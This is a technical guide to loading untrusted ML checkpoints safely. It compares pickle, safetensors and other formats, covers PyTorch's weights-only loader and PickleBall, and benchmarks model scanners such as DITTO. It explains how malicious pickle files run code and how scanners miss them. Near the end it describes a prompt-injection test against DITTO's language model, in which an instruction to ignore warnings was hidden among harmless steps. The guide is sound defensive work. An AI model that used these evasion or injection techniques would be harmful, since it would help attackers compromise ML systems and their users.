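Running cells out of order usually produces a wrong chart or score. In the four-cell notebook, it is a security fault because the outdated variable lets an unapproved checkpoint load without a hash check. The team should therefore move any cell that enforces a security rule into an ordinary module.

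## Choosing a model format and a safe loader

The team's loading module still has to open checkpoints that strangers made. The harm a file can do depends on its format and on the loader, the function that turns the file back into a model. A pickle file can call almost any Python function, while a safetensors file can only describe arrays of numbers. Several other formats are safer than pickle but riskier than safetensors, and a restricted loader can make pickle files safer without changing them.

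### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a program that Python runs on a simple interpreter called the pickle machine. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, where instructions add values to the top or take them off. When the machine reaches the `STOP` instruction, it returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

Many instructions only put plain values, such as numbers and text, on the stack. Qin and colleagues sort the instructions that matter for security into three groups:

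- **Import** instructions fetch a global (a function, class or object) by its module and name.
- **Invoke** instructions call a function or create an object from a class.
- **Alter** instructions change an existing object, for instance by adding an item to a list.

Suppose a training script saves a queue, Python's `deque` type, that contains the size of the last batch, 32 images. Six instructions are enough to rebuild it:

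| Step | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GLOBAL collections deque` | Imports the class `deque` | the class `deque` |
| 2 | `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Adds an empty set of arguments | the class `deque`, `()` |
| 3 | `REDUCE` | Takes both off and calls `deque()` | an empty queue |
| 4 | `BININT1 32` | Adds the number 32 | an empty queue, 32 |
| 5 | `APPEND` | Takes the number off and puts it in the queue | a queue containing 32 |
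| 6 | `STOP` | Returns the queue | nothing |

The six instructions take up 25 bytes. Python normally adds a version marker and some bookkeeping instructions, which do not change the result. Loading even this harmless file imports code, calls it and modifies an object.

The format does not restrict step 1 to harmless names. If the file imported a function that runs shell commands, and step 2 supplied a command as the argument, `REDUCE` would run the command the same way it created the queue. The command would run before `pickle.load` returned anything for the engineer to inspect.

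Pickle allows this because plain values are not enough to rebuild many objects. A class can define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments when Python saves an object. Python writes both into the file, and the pickle machine calls the function during loading. Kellas and colleagues describe a library whose tensor class relies on a function that reads weights from a second file. (Models hold their weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers.) Opening a file during loading is normal for that library but would be suspicious in another, even though the instructions look the same.

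Alter instructions can also be dangerous by themselves, because they can change objects that belong to the running Python program rather than to the model, and so affect what later instructions do.

PyTorch's `torch.save` writes a checkpoint as a ZIP archive, with the pickle program in `data.pkl` and the numbers in a separate folder (*Serialization semantics*, PyTorch, 2026). The numbers usually make up nearly all of the file, and a much simpler format could store them.

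### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to store tensors without executable code. A file consists of an eight-byte header length, a JSON header, and a single block of tensor data.

Take a tensor called `weight` with two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the tensor needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. Its header is:

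```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This line has 62 characters. The library adds two spaces to reach 64, a multiple of eight. The complete file is 96 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8–71 | The header and its two spaces |
| 72–83 | First row, three numbers |
| 84–95 | Second row, three numbers |

Under the Safetensors specification, the offsets 0 and 24 are relative to the start of the block of numbers, which is at byte 8 + 64 = 72. If rows and columns are numbered from zero, the number in row *r* and column *c* starts at byte 72 + 4 × (3*r* + *c*). The last number, in row 1 and column 2, starts at byte 72 + 4 × 5 = 92 and runs to the end of the file.

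Safetensors' reading code, *tensor.rs*, rejects headers larger than 100 million bytes. It requires the first tensor to start at offset 0, every later tensor to start where the previous one ended, and the last tensor to end where the file does, so an attacker cannot hide extra data between or after the tensors. Each tensor's length must also match its shape and number type. If someone changed the shape above to `[2,4]`, the tensor would need 32 bytes, and the loader would stop because the offsets provide only 24.

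The header has no field for a function to call. It can carry free text under the key `__metadata__`, which is harmless unless the team's own code executes it. Kellas and colleagues note that independent audits support the format's reputation for security, although any parser can have bugs. Safe loading also does not rule out a backdoor in the model's weights.

The safer file does not include instructions for building the detector, so the team also needs Python code that creates an empty detector and copies the weights into it. If that code comes from the same stranger as the weights, the original risk returns. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* warns that "PyTorch models are programs" and recommends distributing weights and code separately. The team should take the code from a library it already checks and updates.

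Safetensors has become the default format on the Hugging Face Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use the format to save models.

### Formats that store more than numbers

Some teams want the file to include the model's structure, for example to run the detector in a program not written in Python. However, a format that can express more also gives an attacker more to exploit.

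| Format | What it can express beyond numbers | What that has allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operations, which outside libraries can extend | Operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A complete TensorFlow program, as a graph | File and network access while the model runs |
| Keras (`.keras`, older `.h5`) | Layers that refer to Python classes and functions, or contain Python code | Code execution despite "safe mode", most recently CVE-2026-12481 |
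| TorchScript | Model code in a form that PyTorch can run | Code that runs during loading; CVE-2025-3000, memory corruption in the compiler |
| GGUF | Descriptive metadata, including chat templates for language models | No known dangerous loading operations; the template needs its own check |

Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks through ONNX or SavedModel. ONNX has a smaller range of operations than SavedModel, but it is better suited to running a model than to training it further. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) adds that conversion tools do not support every model. GGUF, a common format for language models, stores its metadata separately from its numbers, much as safetensors does (*CryptoTensors*, 2025).

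A SavedModel file contains no Python, but TensorFlow's operations can write files, and an attacker who can write a file in the right place can often get code to run later. Published descriptions of the format that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI* (2026) calls it inherently more secure than pickle because it cannot directly run arbitrary Python code, while Digregorio and colleagues classify it as allowing arbitrary code execution by design. TensorFlow's developers also warn against loading untrusted models.

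CVE-2025-3000, from Corgea's list of PyTorch advisories, affects `torch.jit.script`, the function that compiles a model into TorchScript. It is not evidence that loading a downloaded TorchScript file can corrupt memory.

### Keras and the limits of "safe mode"

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has had repeated trouble in making an expressive format safe. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model's layers. Lambda layers can contain Python code, and the option `safe_mode`, which is on by default, is supposed to keep such code from loading. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it:

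- In CVE-2025-1550, the description could refer to a Python function outside Keras, such as one that starts another program, and Keras would call it as if it were a layer. Version 3.9 restricted imports to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.
- In CVE-2025-9906, an attacker could use functions inside those trusted modules, including one that turns safe mode off. The developers then limited which objects a file can use and blocked several internal functions.
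- In CVE-2025-9905, Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` for older `.h5` files. Version 3.11.3 applied the option to them.

When the researchers reported the `.h5` flaw, Google's security staff replied that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway, but more bypasses followed. PyPA Advisory Database's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability* (2026) describes one of these, CVE-2026-1462, which let a `.keras` file load an attacker's SavedModel, whose operations ran when the user ran the model. Aikido's *keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) gives 3.13.2 as the fixed version.

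The next flaw was in Keras 3.14.0. According to the PyPA Advisory Database's *Keras* (2026), that version did not enforce the check on Lambda layers when the safe-mode setting was empty (CVE-2026-12481). Corgea lists 3.15.0 as the fixed version. A team that uses Keras needs at least 3.15.0 and should still open files from outside sources only in a sandbox.

Digregorio and colleagues found the same problem in Skops, a library that saves scikit-learn models in an archive with a JSON description. Skops asks the user to approve unfamiliar types before loading. Two of its vulnerabilities arose because it checked some fields of the description but used others to decide what to run, so the user could be shown a harmless type while the file called something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed both.

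XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, also uses JSON but does not have this weakness, because it fixes the model's structure in advance and the file does not need to refer to any code. When the team assesses an unfamiliar format, it should therefore check whether a file can determine which functions the loader calls. Neither the use of JSON nor a reassuring name settles this, although a survey by Digregorio and colleagues found that such wording strongly affects how safe users feel.

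### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch can load pickle-based checkpoints in a restricted mode. With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses its own unpickler, which cannot import new modules while it reads the file. At each `GLOBAL` instruction, the unpickler looks up the name in an allowlist and stops with an error if the name is missing.

The default list in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* includes the functions that rebuild tensors, the class `torch.nn.Parameter`, and the standard Python containers `Counter` and `OrderedDict`. It does not include `deque`, so the loader would reject the harmless six-instruction file.

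PyTorch has used `weights_only=True` by default since version 2.6, unless the caller supplies a different pickle module. With this setting, checkpoints that hold only a state dict, a dictionary of named tensors, normally load without trouble, but checkpoints that hold a whole model object normally fail. The error message lists two fixes. The user can rerun the call with `weights_only=False`, which can execute code from the file, or add the missing name to the allowlist. According to PyTorch, users should do the first only if they trust the source of the file, and the second only if they trust the function they are adding.

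Two environment variables can change the behavior of a whole program:

- `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns the protection on for every call to `torch.load`, even those that ask for it to be off.
- `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns it off for every call that does not set the option.

The team should set the first variable wherever it loads checkpoints from outside sources, and search its container images and start-up scripts for the second. Neither variable affects code that calls `pickle` directly. To find calls in its own code that leave the option unset, the team can use TorchFix, a checker recommended in *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's notice about the new default.

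PyTorch's developers acknowledge that the loader does not protect against files that exhaust memory or processor time, and that it might still allow memory corruption. Researchers have also found more serious failures.

GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) describes CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a checkpoint run commands even with `weights_only=True`. It affected all PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, where that option was off by default, so it exposed users who had followed PyTorch's advice to turn it on for safety.

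Version 2.10.0 is the minimum because it fixes CVE-2026-24747, a memory-corruption flaw. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes the flaw to two missing checks. The loader did not check that an object was a dictionary before applying instructions for filling dictionaries to it, or that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. An attacker could exploit either fault without importing a forbidden function. Safetensors checks every tensor's declared size against its data and has no instructions that alter objects.

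An allowlist of names also fails if a listed module has been replaced in the user's environment, as *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) showed. The team should therefore load checkpoints in a fresh environment built from its own locked dependency list, where the model's publisher cannot install or change anything.

### Why some libraries turn the protection off

The allowlist suits plain PyTorch tensors, but many libraries also save their own classes. Kellas and colleagues could analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model used a global that the default loader blocks. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

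Only 36 globals caused all these refusals, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Some could be safe to add to the list, but each user would have to work out which. Library maintainers face complaints when a model that used to load stops loading, and the easiest fix is to switch off the restriction inside the library.

For example, the loading function in the text-processing library flair calls `torch.load` with the protection off because one of flair's models, which has more than a million downloads, uses globals outside the allowlist. Someone who follows the model's instructions calls only the flair function and may never see the setting. Hugging Face's scanner flagged the model's imports, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

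An unsafe call of this kind can itself be a vulnerability. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* of February 26, 2026 reports one in another flair function, `load_language_model`, as CVE-2026-3071. When the team adopts a library, it should search the library's source as well as its own code for `weights_only=False`.

### PickleBall: a separate allowlist for each library

PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single allowlist with one for each type of model. It generates each list from the library's source code before anyone opens the untrusted file. This works because a harmless file should need only the classes and functions that rebuild the model, and the library defines most of these.

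The analysis produces one list of globals that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may call. Suppose a library has a class `Model` whose weights are a `Tensor`, and `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name. PickleBall proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with `Model`. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to the import list and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes, here `Tensor`.
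2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue. Because this class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function `read_weights_to_tensor` to both lists and queues the types of its arguments. The only argument is plain text, which needs no import.
3. The queue is empty, so the analysis ends.

During loading, PickleBall replaces Python's `pickle` module and enforces the lists. A file for this library can create a `Model` and call `read_weights_to_tensor`, but cannot call a function that starts a shell.

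If a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall puts an empty stand-in on the stack and continues loading. The stand-in raises a security error if anything tries to use it. Many checkpoints contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run the model, and the stand-in lets these checkpoints load without importing the unlisted code.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They counted a benign model as loaded only if it gave the same result as when loaded with ordinary pickle. The table separates the YOLO object detectors, which are closest to the team's model, from the rest.

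| Models | Number | Weights-only loader | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 84 | Blocked 84 | Blocked 84 |
| Benign YOLO detectors | 63 | Loaded 0 | Loaded 19 |
| Other benign models | 189 | Loaded 157 | Loaded 182 |
| All benign models | 252 | Loaded 157 (62.3%) | Loaded 201 (79.8%) |

Outside YOLO, PickleBall loaded 96% of the benign models. The YOLO files often use inconsistent names for the same class, such as `models.common.Conv` where the library has `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, and PickleBall's lists contain only the library's version. Qin and colleagues add that some YOLO models need risky functions such as `getattr`. The overall rate of 79.8% depends heavily on how many YOLO detectors the test included and is too optimistic for a team that works mainly with them.

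PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but none was designed to defeat it. Existing scanners had found 82 of them, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall's policies also allow more than the models need. The YOLOv11 models in the test used 63 imports and 11 calls, while the policy allowed 1,816 imports and 61 calls. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm, though the researchers knew of no such attack and left the question open.

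PickleBall added an average of 2.62% to loading time, with a median of 0.42 milliseconds. The baseline was the pickle machine written in Python, not the faster C version that Python normally uses, so the slowdown in practice could be larger. Creating a policy took 9 to 30 seconds per library, and a team would have to repeat this only when the library changes. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers first had to edit about 10 to 100 lines of source code by hand so that the analysis could process it.

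### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% contained pickle files, and 21% offered models only in that format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

Qin and colleagues later counted 10,023 repositories that were created between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models. The most popular pickle-based file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

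The 44.9% and 9.3% figures do not establish a fall in pickle's share, because the March 2025 count covers popular repositories of every age, including many from before safetensors was common, while the later count covers only repositories created since the start of July 2025. The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle by file extension, while Qin and colleagues also checked files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and excluded 580 that did not use pickle. The low share among new repositories suggests that publishers increasingly choose other formats, but measuring a fall would require counting the same kind of repository at both dates.

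The team may well want an older detector, so it still needs a procedure for handling pickle files. It also needs to be careful with repositories that offer both formats. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model to safetensors, and a program could load the pickle file by mistake.

### A decision procedure

For each outside checkpoint, the team can go through these steps in order and stop at the first that works:

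1. **Use the publisher's safetensors file, if there is one.** Build the detector with code from a trusted library and load the numbers into it. Set the loader to require safetensors, so that it fails instead of falling back to a pickle file. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the option is `use_safetensors=True`.
2. **Try the weights-only loader.** Use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, in a fresh environment on an isolated machine. If the checkpoint loads, save its tensors as safetensors and use only the new file from then on.
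3. **Review the refused globals.** The function `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists them without loading the file, although it can miss types that the file constructs during loading. A reviewer reads the code of each one. If all are harmless, the team permits them for this load only, with `safe_globals` in a `with` block, and then converts the file. It should never permit `getattr`, which can reach many other functions from an object already in memory.
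4. **Try PickleBall, if the model's library is known and trusted.** Convert the model if it loads and gives sensible results.
5. **Convert the checkpoint with the ordinary loader in a disposable sandbox, or choose another model.** This is the likely outcome for many YOLO detectors.

If the team needs a format that includes the model's structure, it can export to ONNX after these steps. An outside file already in ONNX, SavedModel, Keras or TorchScript format should go to the sandbox first.

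### The risk in conversion

Conversion makes a checkpoint safer for everyone who loads it later, but somebody has to open the original first. For a checkpoint that contains a whole model object, step 5 comes down to this:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

model = torch.load("detector.pt", weights_only=False)  # can run code from the file
save_file(model.state_dict(), "detector.safetensors")
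```

If the checkpoint is malicious, its code runs on the fourth line, before the script has written anything. The conversion machine must therefore have no network connection, credentials or access to other data. Unpickling outside files on this machine is an exception to the team's rule against it, and the team should write that exception into the rule. After each conversion, the team copies out only the safetensors file and destroys the machine. Otherwise, code from one checkpoint could tamper with the next.

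The team has to treat the new file as untrusted too, because malicious code could have written anything under that name. On a clean machine, the safetensors loader checks the file's structure. The team then compares the names and shapes of the tensors with those the trusted detector code expects, and measures the detector's accuracy on its own photographs. Malicious code could also have changed the weights during conversion, but this gives a dishonest publisher no more control over them, since the publisher could have put the same weights in the original file.

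Even without malicious code, conversion can introduce mistakes. A state dict does not contain the detector's list of object names or expected image size, so the team has to copy these from the model's documentation or configuration and check them. The team can also run the original and converted detectors on the same photographs inside the sandbox and compare the boxes. A difference points to a conversion mistake, but a match is not evidence of safety, because code from the checkpoint could have falsified the comparison.

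The registry should hold the converted file and its hash. The log should record the original's hash so that the team can trace the model if someone later reports the original as malicious. The original should be kept in a separate archive that production machines cannot read. If the team also saves its own fine-tuned models as safetensors, its servers never need to load a pickle checkpoint, so the team can ban pickle loading in serving code completely and enforce the ban with a simple pattern.

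## Scanning model files before they are loaded

If a publisher offers a checkpoint only as a pickle file, a team that wants to use it has to load that file. A model scanner first inspects the file without running its instructions, so that the team can reject harmful files and decide how carefully to handle the rest. The open-source scanners PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling base their verdicts mainly on the names of the globals that a file imports, which makes them fast but also causes many of their errors.

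### From imported names to a verdict

PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file and collects the module and name of every global, without importing anything. It then looks up each global in its lists. In the six-instruction file that rebuilds a queue, the only global to look up is `collections deque`. The tool's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, gives the example of a model that imports `eval`. PickleScan's report names the function and the file inside the archive where it occurs, but doesn't show what code `eval` would run.

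Protect AI describes ModelScan as a tool that searches a model file's bytes for known signs of unsafe code and ranks them by severity, from low to critical. It also reads some formats other than pickle. In a TensorFlow SavedModel, for example, it reports operations that read or write files.

Fickling, from Trail of Bits, translates the pickle instructions into equivalent Python code and analyzes it without running it, so it can check for function calls whose results are never used. Most calls in an ordinary checkpoint create parts of the model, so an unused result suggests the call is there for its side effects, such as running a command. However, Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) explains that an unsafe import affects the verdict much more than an unused result does. DefectDojo's *Fickling* lists five possible verdicts, from `LIKELY_SAFE` to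 `OVERTLY_MALICIOUS`.

### Denylists, allowlists and mixtures

Python libraries contain far more functions than any scanner's developers can review, so the errors a scanner makes depend largely on how it treats functions they haven't reviewed.

| Policy | Scanner | Treatment of an unreviewed name | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | ModelScan | Passes it | Misses harmful functions that nobody listed |
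| Allowlist | Fickling | Flags it | Flags harmless functions that nobody listed |
| Mixed | PickleScan | Calls it suspicious, not dangerous | Depends on what the team does with "suspicious" files |

GitLab's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* (2026) describes a typical denylist failure. The denylist in PickleScan 1.0.3 omitted at least seven Python standard library modules that can run commands or code, and the scanner reported that files using them were clean. Version 1.0.4 fixed this in March 2026.

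Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that a complete denylist is impossible because it would have to cover almost every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, the company uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, whose scanners did not detect it.

Fickling, Trail of Bits' pickle scanner, instead checks imports against an allowlist built for machine learning. An import qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. The company compiled the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because the clean files also came from Hugging Face and the malicious ones were copies of clean files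 with payloads added.

According to PyPI's *Fickling*, a program has to turn this list on before it loads any models, and the list then works as a restricted loader. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling's default check, by contrast, permits only a few built-in names, so it flags almost every real model. This difference is probably why the false-positive rate was 1% in Trail of Bits' test and 99.5% in the DITTO study described below.

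JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and lead some to switch the check off, as the flair library did with PyTorch's weights-only loader. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, prefers a denylist that a research team keeps up to date. But a denylist can be updated only after someone finds a gap in it. JFrog reported three PickleScan flaws on June 29, 2025, and the fixes arrived on September 2.

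### Why a name cannot settle the matter

YOLO object detectors show the limits of both kinds of list. Qin and colleagues found 21 benign files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe", most of them fine-tuned YOLO models. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling also flagged all 21. Most of these files import `getattr`, which YOLO11 uses to find its prediction method.

Another benign model in the study uses `getattr` to look up fixed training settings. To tell harmless uses from an attack, a scanner has to determine which object the file passes to `getattr`, which attribute it fetches and how it uses the result.

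Attackers could use `getattr` if it were on a scanner's allowlist, but putting it on a denylist makes the scanner flag every detector that needs it. Trail of Bits' criteria exclude `getattr` because it reads attributes. If the example team relied on any of these scanners, it would repeatedly get the same false alarm on its detectors, and its reviewers might start approving such files without reading them.

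### How DITTO examines the context

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines how a file uses each name:

1. It calls the function that would normally load the file, such as `torch.load`. The framework unpacks the archive and finds the pickle instructions, and DITTO intercepts them before Python can run them.
2. It simulates the instructions on its own stack. When one of them would import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, DITTO adds a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs.
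3. It works backwards from each security-relevant operation, keeps the steps that contributed to it and discards the rest.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, with the instruction that a benign file should call functions only to load a model's structure and weights. The language model describes how the file uses each risky name, then answers "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

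For one malicious file, DITTO kept two of the 258 steps recorded by the simulation: the import of `eval` and the call that passed it a string of code. Across the benchmark, step 3 reduced the average amount of text given to the language model by 89%. Without step 3, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO gave no verdict on eight files.

DITTO does further analysis when it finds a name outside the allowlist, whereas Fickling's default check flags the name immediately. However, DITTO depends on using the right loading function. By default, it chooses one based on the file extension, which can be misleading, so the team should specify the function it intends to use.

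### Results on 1,051 files

Qin and colleagues tested the four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. In the table, "not flagged" covers malicious files that a scanner either passed as safe or gave no verdict on, and is calculated from the study's figures.

| Scanner | Scanning coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Malicious files not flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
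| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 of 92 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 7 of 92 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 of 92 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0 of 92 | 4.2 |

The error rates cover only files that the scanners finished scanning, so PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0% excludes seven malicious files that it could not scan. A team that loads files its scanner could not scan would load all seven, or 7.6% of the malicious files. With ModelScan, it would load the seven malicious files that the scanner passed and the nine that it could not scan, or 17% of the malicious files.

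The benchmark consists of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, the 21 that the hub had wrongly labeled unsafe, nine attack files that the researchers built, and 336 files from the test of PickleBall. These files are not a random sample of the hub, and the selection probably makes ModelScan's coverage look worse than it would be in ordinary use. ModelScan finished scanning only 69.5% of the files without a valid hub result, but all except two of the PickleBall files.

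The selection has less effect on PickleScan's false-positive rate, which would fall only from 28.7% to about 27% if the 21 mislabeled files were left out.

The researchers also checked the labels they had taken from earlier work, and found that one of the 84 files Kellas and colleagues had counted as malicious was harmless. They read the instructions in the file, a model for judging the sentiment of tweets, and ran it in a sandbox.

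DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in its benchmark, but a scanner that misses 3% of malicious files would still have about a 6% chance of doing the same. Most of those files also predate DITTO, whereas future attackers can study it and design files to evade it.

### Changing the language model

DITTO uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. Qin and colleagues repeated the test with two other language models and left everything else unchanged.

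| Language model | False alarms among 959 benign files | Misses among 92 malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 (average of three runs) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 |

The 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were harmless demonstrations of an attack, such as a file that runs a command to print a message. But a scanner should flag all such files, because loading a checkpoint does not require a shell command and an attacker can make a harmful command look trivial. The team should record which language model it uses and repeat the benchmark before switching models.

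With the default model, DITTO produced 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven cases, the language model's output described normal behavior but still ended with "likely malicious". In the other 13, the model had too little information about the file to rule out an attack. DITTO keeps the steps behind each verdict, so a reviewer can quickly spot the contradictory answers.

The language model also reads text that the file's publisher controls, which makes prompt injection possible. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps, along with an instruction to ignore warnings, and DITTO still flagged the file. One such test is weak evidence that DITTO would withstand a determined attacker. Sending the steps to an outside service can also reveal details of a private model.

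### How scanners miss malicious files

The simplest reason scanners miss malicious files is an incomplete denylist, a problem that has affected both PickleScan and Fickling. GitLab lists several advisories in which Fickling's default check rated a malicious file `LIKELY_SAFE`, even though Fickling can flag nearly every benign model. In some cases, the check's list of unsafe imports lacked a function from Python's standard library. In others, an import disappeared when Fickling translated the file into Python.

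Scanners also miss files because they unpack archives differently from the program that loads them. JFrog points out that PickleScan has to interpret a file exactly as PyTorch would. In two of the three flaws JFrog reported, PickleScan stopped with an error on files that PyTorch could load. In the DITTO study, all three older scanners failed on the seven test files of this kind, so running a second one would not have helped.

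CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had missed, probably because of an unusual compression format. PickleScan also had trouble with damaged files, because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs each instruction as it reads the file, so harmful code can run before Python reaches the damaged part.

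A third cause is that a file can set state that makes a later instruction import a different function from the one a scanner expects. Qin and colleagues built two test files that do this. ModelScan did not flag either, and Fickling failed on both because of a bug. PickleScan flagged both for an unfamiliar import but did not identify the function they would run. DITTO tracks such state changes and flagged both for the right reason.

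PickleScan's success on these two files suggests that Qin and colleagues counted its reports of unknown names as flags. A team that acts only on names marked "dangerous" would probably get fewer false alarms than the study found, but could not count on a false-negative rate as low as the study's.

### A second comparison

In *Detecting AI Pickling*, Nice (2026) tested whether static analysis can screen model files before they move from public hubs into a company's internal registry. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, published the study on March 12, 2026. Nice saved models in three common ways, inserted malicious instructions into some of them, and ran four tools on the files: PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and pickletools. Pickletools is Python's own disassembler, and it lists a file's instructions for a person or another program to interpret.

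The tools could detect the inserted instructions, but some flagged too many benign models and others missed malicious files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail rule based on one tool is brittle. This agrees with the DITTO study's findings on the older scanners, although Nice did not test DITTO.

### What a false-positive rate costs

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, 10 of them malicious, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each false alarm. PickleScan's false-positive rate gives 9,990 × 0.287 ≈ 2,867 false alarms, which take about 717 hours to review. DITTO's rate gives 9,990 × 0.007 ≈ 70 false alarms, which take about 17.5 hours. The table uses each scanner's published error rates, on the assumption that the scanner finishes every file.

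| Scanner | False alarms | Hours of review | Share of flagged files that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 490 | 122 | 1 in 54 |
| PickleScan | 2,867 | 717 | 1 in 288 |
| Fickling | 9,940 | 2,485 | 1 in 1,000 |
| DITTO | 70 | 17.5 | 1 in 8 |

The share of malicious files in the whole collection is also one in 1,000, so a file that Fickling's default check flags is hardly more likely to be malicious than a file picked at random. DITTO would need about 12 hours of computing time for the 10,000 files, compared with 34 minutes for PickleScan, but it would save about 700 hours of human work.

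Malicious files may be rarer than this among popular models. Qin and colleagues manually examined 706 files from widely used Hugging Face repositories and found no malicious ones. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, the number of false alarms would hardly change, but only about one in 71 files that DITTO flagged would be malicious.

### The labels on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded files and shows the result on the model's page. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists each file's imports and highlights suspicious ones. The hub also runs the antivirus program ClamAV, which does not cover pickle exploits. Hugging Face calls its lists of safe and unsafe imports a best-effort service that is "not 100% foolproof".

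Among the pickle files that Qin and colleagues collected from popular repositories, the labels were:

| Label | Files | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | Did not inspect these by hand |
| Caution | 2,998 | Did not inspect these by hand |
| Unsafe | 21 | All harmless |
| No valid result | 685 | All harmless |

Every "unsafe" label in the sample was wrong. The label may still be useful, because the sample covers only popular models and Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them. A "safe" label does not guarantee that a file is safe, since it depends on the same lists of names. A third of the files with a scan result are labeled "caution", which is too many for most teams to investigate.

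The hub also offers a scanner from JFrog that examines how a file uses any code it contains, because code inside model weights "is not always malicious" (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*).

If the hub's label for a file is missing, the team can usually still scan the file itself. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on the 685 files without a valid result, it finished scanning 98.4% of them. The team should run its own scan on the exact file it intends to load and treat the hub's label as additional information.

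### Setting a policy for each result

The team's scanning script needs a rule for every way a scan can end. PickleScan and ModelScan both report the outcome as an exit code that the script can read.

| Outcome | PickleScan | ModelScan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 0 | 0 | Continue with the loading procedure |
| Something found | 1 | 1 | Hold the file |
| Scan failed | 2 | 2 | Block the file |
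| No supported file | No separate code | 3 | Block the file |
| Incorrect command | No separate code | 4 | Correct the command and scan again |

A script that stops only on exit code 1 would let every failed scan through. Even exit code 0 does not mean that ModelScan scanned every file in a folder, because the tool can skip some files and finish the others. The `--show-skipped` option lists the skipped files, which the team should treat as unscanned.

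When the result is "could not scan", JFrog recommends removing the model, whatever the reason for the failure. The team can retry once on the scanning machine, with an updated scanner or the correct loading function. If there is still no verdict, it should choose another model or send the file only to the disposable conversion machine. A well-known publisher does not justify an exception, because attackers hijack respected accounts.

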